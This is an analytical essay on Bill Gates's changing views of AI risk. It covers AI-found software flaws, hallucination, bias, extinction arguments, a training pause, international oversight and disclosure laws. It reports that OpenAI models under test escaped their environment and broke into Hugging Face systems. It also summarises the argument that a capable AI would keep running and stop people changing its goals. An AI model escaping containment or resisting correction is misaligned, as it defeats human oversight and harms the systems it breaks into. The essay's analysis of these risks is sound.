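Once a flaw is discovered, an attacker needs only one method that works on one machine worth attacking, while a defender has to write a fix that breaks nothing else, test it and get it to every operator, who must then install it. Publishing the fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the new code with the old. A machine is in danger from when an attacker has a working method until its operator installs the fix. If AI gives attackers a method sooner and operators install fixes no faster, machines will be in danger for longer.

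Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, became a test case in October 2026. Either could let an outsider run commands on a server. Tolmo, an engineer who had reported problems in the same code during a 2024 audit, dates the flaws to 2012 in *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. In 2024, nobody knew how to turn them into an attack. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) reports that PHP's small security team disagreed over fixes that might break other software, and that the work stalled repeatedly.

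Researchers at the security firm Calif then built a working attack with the help of an OpenAI model and reported it on 11 August 2026. OpenAI and two other security firms found the same flaws. A small group kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while developers changed some 200 files and wrote more than 10,000 lines of code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). The largest hosting companies got the fix first. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, published the fix on 21 October, a day early, after details had leaked and Calif had accidentally posted a video of its attack.

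Some attackers tried to exploit the flaws soon after the fix, and others had already started. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix. Those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls as well as the breach of that network. But the mass break-ins many had expected did not happen. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributed this to the secrecy and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and thought that defenders might be less lucky next time.

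By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The quiet outcome can't settle this, because it may be a result of the emergency response. The danger has not passed. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive the fix. PHP's developers no longer update versions older than 8.2, and at least 758,000 internet addresses were running unsupported versions.

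So AI helped defenders find a usable attack before most criminals did, and this proof of danger ended a two-year argument about whether to act. AI did much less to address the shortage of developers or the unmaintained servers. The same imbalance appears elsewhere. Microsoft fixed a record 600-plus flaws in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations controlled access to an unreleased model, had found over ten thousand serious flaws by August, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Gates warns of "turbulent AI era"* (2026), and people must check and repair each one.

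Glasswing gives selected defenders a head start by keeping the model from everyone else. In August 2026, 154 organisations, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking for wider access, particularly for hospitals, water utilities and local governments that lack security staff. Gates had asked in 2023 for security teams to have the latest tools. Wider access would protect more organisations that can't defend themselves, but each new user increases the risk that the tool will leak or be misused.

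Some attacks may have no criminal behind them. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Virtualization Review's *AI's Double Warning* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reconstructed what had happened using AI, but only after the break-in.

Gates wrote in August 2026 that attackers were gaining powerful abilities faster than defenders could patch. In December he said he would be "stunned" if any week in the next several years passed without a significant cyber event in the news (Bragg, 2026, *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*). He still expects AI to guard banks and power grids, but now sees a risk in relying on it, because switching it off could cut power to hospitals or disable a country's defences. The PHP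 case fits his worry about patching, but defenders found the flaws in time to protect many of the largest sites, so it does not show that attackers are winning overall.

### Why models make things up

Hallucination usually involves no attacker to outpace, so the problem is only whether developers can fix the fault. That depends on its cause. According to Gates, hallucination results from how a model predicts words instead of searching for text. In his pancake example, flour might get a probability of 60 percent as the next word, milk 10 percent and gravel almost nothing. If the program picks flour, the model recalculates with flour in the text, and eggs become more likely.

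Unlike a search, which returns nothing when it finds no match, a model always has a most likely next word, even when it lacks the information. Many chatbots now search the web first and add the results to the text the model works from. This helps, but the model can still misreport a page's contents or rely on an outdated page.

Gates rejected the view that hallucination is inherent. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024) defended it with a mathematical proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They numbered all possible models and all possible questions 1, 2, 3 and so on. They then defined the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the right answer to question 2 as something other than the outputs of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from the question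 with its own number onward.

The proof shows that no model can answer every conceivable question correctly. It does not show that models must invent hotels, because it constructs the right answers so that every model gets some wrong. It also counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Gates meant confident falsehoods, which a model can avoid by declining to answer.

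Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, explained in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why models so seldom decline to answer. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training alone. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage that by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining.

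Kalai and colleagues propose setting a confidence level *t* in the instructions and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing, so it would do better to decline.

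In OpenAI's own results, a model that declined more questions gave far fewer wrong answers. On a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini almost always answered, and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions, and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. A ranking by right answers alone would put the older model first. These results support Gates's claim that developers can reduce hallucination, but users get fewer answers, and companies may not want to sell a chatbot that declines so often.

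Errors were still common in 2026. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote in the US midterms, and 14 percent of October's answers were wrong or outdated, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the non-profit says it got comparable results on the web version. The figures include outdated answers as well as invented ones, so they don't measure hallucination alone, though both kinds of error can mislead voters.

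### Bias

Gates hoped that models could handle bias as a self-aware person does, by noticing an assumption and resisting it. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) found that noticing was not enough for eight models that developers had trained to avoid prejudice. Such models can pass tests that ask about prejudice directly, but these eight still showed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health when asked to pair words or choose between two people.

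In another test, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs, randomly varying the applicants' apparent race and gender. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. The differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. The bias in favor of women is the opposite of Gates's example, a model that assumes doctors are men, perhaps because developers overcorrected. An employer who checked only for bias against women would have missed the bias against Black men.

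## Superintelligence, a pause and new rules

In 2023 Gates set aside AI that could learn any task, which might be "a decade or a century" away, and the superintelligence that might follow, so that they would not crowd out more immediate risks. The new laws he gave as his third reason for optimism therefore dealt only with those immediate risks. In 2026 he asked for laws and institutions that would deal with both the immediate and the longer-term risks.

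### Gates on superintelligence before the essay

In a January 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Bill Gates distinguished two threats. The first was that machines might replace workers fast enough to cause serious trouble within 20 to 30 years. The second, further off, was that a "strong AI" that controlled resources might have goals that conflicted with people's. He thought both deserved study but did not want to stop or slow anything. A week later he wrote on Reddit, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", and added that he didn't understand why some people were not (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015).

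In *The Age of AI has begun*, four months before the July 2023 essay, Gates wrote that superintelligent AIs "are in our future". Signals travel about 100,000 times faster in silicon than in the brain, so a program that could learn anything would soon outpace people. But he thought the breakthroughs behind ChatGPT had not brought such a program much closer, because AI still could not control the physical world or set its own goals. He therefore considered the problem of control "no more urgent" than before.

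Gates never claimed that superintelligence posed no danger. In March 2023 he wrote that the danger had not become more urgent, which leaves open how urgent it already was, and in July he declined to discuss it. Postponing the discussion is a problem because, by his own range of dates, superintelligence might arrive in a decade. If governments need years to build institutions that could cope with it, they had little time to spare in 2023.

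### Whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument of people who put extinction first. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a capable AI may pursue something slightly different. Whatever its goal, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops anyone from changing the goal. If it can also improve its own design, it may become far more capable than its developers before they notice the mistake, and then they can no longer correct it. People could also cause a catastrophe by using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, even if the AI has no goals of its own.

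*Big bang, low bar* argues for taking such scenarios seriously even if they are unlikely, because the worse a disaster would be, the smaller its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. Few people would board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. But airlines can estimate that chance from past flights, and nobody has comparable data on extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent. That estimate is an opinion, and the true chance could be higher or lower.

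Those who put present harms first argue that extinction is speculative, while biased software and lost privacy are already real problems. They also argue that talk of extinction does damage. The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that it encourages countries to race one another and lets a few technology executives dominate the debate on regulation. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, sees such talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

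Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that fear of extinction drove the boom in AI investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the boom and the fear. One member of the group works for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the call for a pause, so they are not neutral, but their demand for evidence is fair.

Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.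 Only in the second experiment did people who read them rate the impact of present harms lower, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result just missed significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

So reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least for the few minutes that the experiments covered. Legislatures and research funders may differ, because time or money they spend on one problem is not available for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave this question open. But some measures help with both kinds of risk. For example, a regulator whose staff can test a model for bias is better placed to test it for dangerous abilities. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall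 and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that the harms may also be connected. AI that spreads falsehoods, for instance, could make it harder for governments to respond to a pandemic. Gates was right that neither concern should displace the other, but he had little reason to fear that discussing superintelligence would draw attention away from current harms.

### The call for a pause

The letter that Gates rejected asked for less than he implied. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the halt be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter said it was not asking for "a pause on AI development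 in general", and it would not have stopped anyone from using GPT-4.

Gates first objected to a pause on practical grounds. *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (Rigby) quotes him asking in April 2023 "who they're saying could stop" and whether every country would agree. *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that he told ABC News the same year that you are probably hurting yourself if you "just pause the good guys". In the July essay he turned this into a security argument, saying that nobody should "temporarily keep people from implementing new developments in AI" because defenders need the latest tools and criminals will not stop making new ones.

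The letter would have halted the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so Gates's word "implementing" is inaccurate. Security teams could have kept building tools with GPT-4. Criminals were not training rivals to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and attackers mostly relied on models that a few companies had made. A halt at those companies would have delayed stronger tools for both attackers and defenders.

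The argument is stronger when applied to governments and companies that could afford to train such a model and might refuse to stop. The signatories said everyone had to take part but did not explain how to achieve this, and in 2023 countries had no agreed way to check what others were training. A halt that American companies obeyed and Chinese companies ignored would have had the effect Gates feared. Even a complete halt would have had a drawback for defenders, because stronger models later found flaws in PHP that people had failed to turn into an attack.

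The laboratories did not pause in 2023. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. A company can evidently stop part of its training without withdrawing its existing products, but one company's short, voluntary halt does not answer Gates's question about everyone else.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Gates proposed in 2023 that governments consider a global body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to prevent an arms race in cyberweapons. He credited the nuclear non-proliferation regime with preventing all-out nuclear war, though no one can show that it did. The regime helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, but many strategists think fear of retaliation did more to keep the superpowers from fighting.

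IAEA inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A government declares what it holds and where. Inspectors then count and measure the material, fit seals and cameras that reveal whether anyone has moved it between visits, and wipe surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot stop a weapons programme itself. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

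Plutonium is scarce, hard to make and detectable, whereas a trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing anything from the original computer. Inspectors also have no equivalent of the eight-kilogram threshold for plutonium, because developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, and sometimes find new abilities after release. The specialised chips used to train models are more like plutonium. Few companies can make the best ones, and a large training run needs many thousands of them in buildings that consume as much power as a town. Inspectors could count chips, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips, so any limit would need frequent revision.

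The nuclear treaty also lets five states keep their weapons, and those states accept inspections only voluntarily and in part. Two of them, the United States and China, lead in AI. A body that copied this arrangement would have the least authority over the governments most likely to take part in the race Gates wanted to prevent.

No such body existed by December 2026. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments, but neither can inspect anything. A network of public AI institutes from several countries compares methods of testing models. An article from the National University of Singapore proposes building an international agency on that network, starting with willing states instead of waiting for a universal treaty. This would get testing standards in place sooner, though it would not bind countries that stayed out.

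### Labelling deepfakes and disclosing AI

Lawmakers have gone further with Gates's more modest proposals, to label deepfakes and to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI.

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose it, though the duty is lighter for art and satire. Developers must put a machine-readable mark in their systems' output, and those with products already on the market got a few extra months to comply. China has required visible labels and hidden ones in the file since September 2025.

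The United States has no general federal law on labelling deepfakes. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gave websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. In 2024 the federal telecommunications regulator ruled that an old law against automated calls covered cloned voices. This is the kind of adaptation Gates had in mind. More than half the states have passed laws on election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck down two of California's in 2025, one because it violated freedom of speech. Gates asked for clarity about which deepfakes are legal but didn't mention that American legislators have limited power to ban false political speech.

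California already had a disclosure law when Gates wrote his essay. Since 2019 it has banned companies and campaigns from using undisclosed bots to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. Since January 2026 it has also required companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, to identify themselves as AI if users might reasonably be misled. They must also remind children of this at least every three hours.

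These disclosure laws work best on people who want to obey them. A company may label its advertisements, but a fraudster using a cloned voice will not disclose it. Disclosure also doesn't help when users already know they are dealing with AI. Gates worried in 2026 that children would become attached to AI companions that never get angry with them, and this can happen even when a child knows the companion is software.

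### What changed in 2026

Gates's annual letter of January 2026 was still optimistic, though with "footnotes", as Fortune (2026) described it. Seven months later he told Axios that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

He gave two reasons for speaking out in August. First, AI had improved much faster than he expected, especially in programming, the subject he knows best. He had considered only two demonstrations in his life revolutionary, the graphical interface in 1980 and OpenAI's model in 2022. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, became the third, and The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes his reaction to finding that it programmed better than he did: "What the hell?" Second, AI companies had passed points at which they had once promised to be more cautious.

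Gates listed five of these in his interview with GeekWire:

- AI makes it easier to build a biological weapon.
- AI makes it easier to launch a cyberattack.
- People become emotionally dependent on machines.
- AI eliminates large numbers of jobs.
- People lose control of the technology.

He said, "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds." The evidence for this is uneven. The claim about cyberattacks is well supported. On biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make one, so they responded to the warning but did not stop. Gates himself described the research on children and relationships as small and mixed, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute, and employment figures do not yet show mass job losses. On control, OpenAI's models escaped their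 test environment in July 2026, but people detected and contained the break-in.

Gates's view changed most on the risk of losing control of AI. He told GeekWire that he used to expect a loss of control "many years from now" but was no longer convinced of that. He referred to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, who had said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable. *Guest essay*, an abridged version of the August text, makes the milder point that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend", which a system can do without being superintelligent. Loss of control now met the test Gates had set in 2023 for including a risk on his list, which was that it was already present or soon would be.

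He also became more open to slowing AI development. In the August essay, as Hutchinson reported, he wrote that he "would likely support" a credible plan to slow AI worldwide. He did not expect one, because economic and geopolitical pressures were too strong. In 2023 he had treated others' unwillingness to stop as a reason to oppose a pause, but he now treats it as the obstacle to a slowdown he would probably welcome.

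### Mandatory monitoring and new institutions

Gates's most specific safety proposal concerns AI that can design new molecules and might therefore help someone engineer a disease. He wants governments to require monitoring of every such model, free or commercial, and to prevent companies from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring.

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI built to find medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. These were only designs, and a terrorist would still have to make and test the substance. The experiment also shows why the rule would be hard to write, since it would cover much ordinary drug research. Free models are even harder to regulate, because no one can make people leave the monitoring on once they can download a model and run it on their own computers. A strict version of the rule would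 therefore forbid publishing some models.

American federal policy was far from this. Under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, but the order forbids making this a licensing requirement. Gates asked what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen if a model crossed it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me", he told GeekWire. The first question also applies to his own list, since he gave no measure for any of its five thresholds. The EU, by contrast, already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

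Gates wants new national bodies that can set priorities across departments, because a labour ministry may understand jobs but not weapons. He also wants a new international organisation, and the IAEA is no longer his only model for it. It would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protected the ozone layer, and he thinks it would need some cooperation between the United States and China.

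The additions fix part of the 2023 proposal by giving outsiders a reason to join, which the pause letter lacked. Aviation authorities write common technical standards, and a country can refuse entry to aircraft from places that do not meet them. The ozone treaty of 1987 restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for the change. But manufacturers soon found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, while a company that gives up training a stronger model has nothing comparable to sell.

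### Responses to the 2026 essay

The Michael Dukakis Institute, which runs its own programme on AI governance, welcomed the essay and listed where its positions matched Gates's. TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026) predicted resistance from Silicon Valley and from a Trump administration that blamed "doomer" attitudes. A court found in 2000 that Microsoft had abused its monopoly, and Gates conceded to The New York Times that his wealth and his record at the company might make him a flawed messenger.

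The most useful objection came from Oren Etzioni, the critic of the token tax. He told ABC News that Gates had "the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places", and that the United States needs better policies from its existing agencies rather than new agencies. He saw a contradiction between waiting for new institutions and Gates's own line, "We do not have the luxury of moving slowly", as Hutchinson reported. Gates concedes that the framework will take years to build, so he wants to start at once. Relying on existing agencies is faster for problems that one agency can handle, such as fraud with cloned voices. It is less effective for a model that threatens jobs, power grids and public health together, or for one that a company trains abroad.

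Etzioni also asked what would happen if America slowed down and its rivals overtook it. Gates had asked supporters of a pause much the same question three years earlier.
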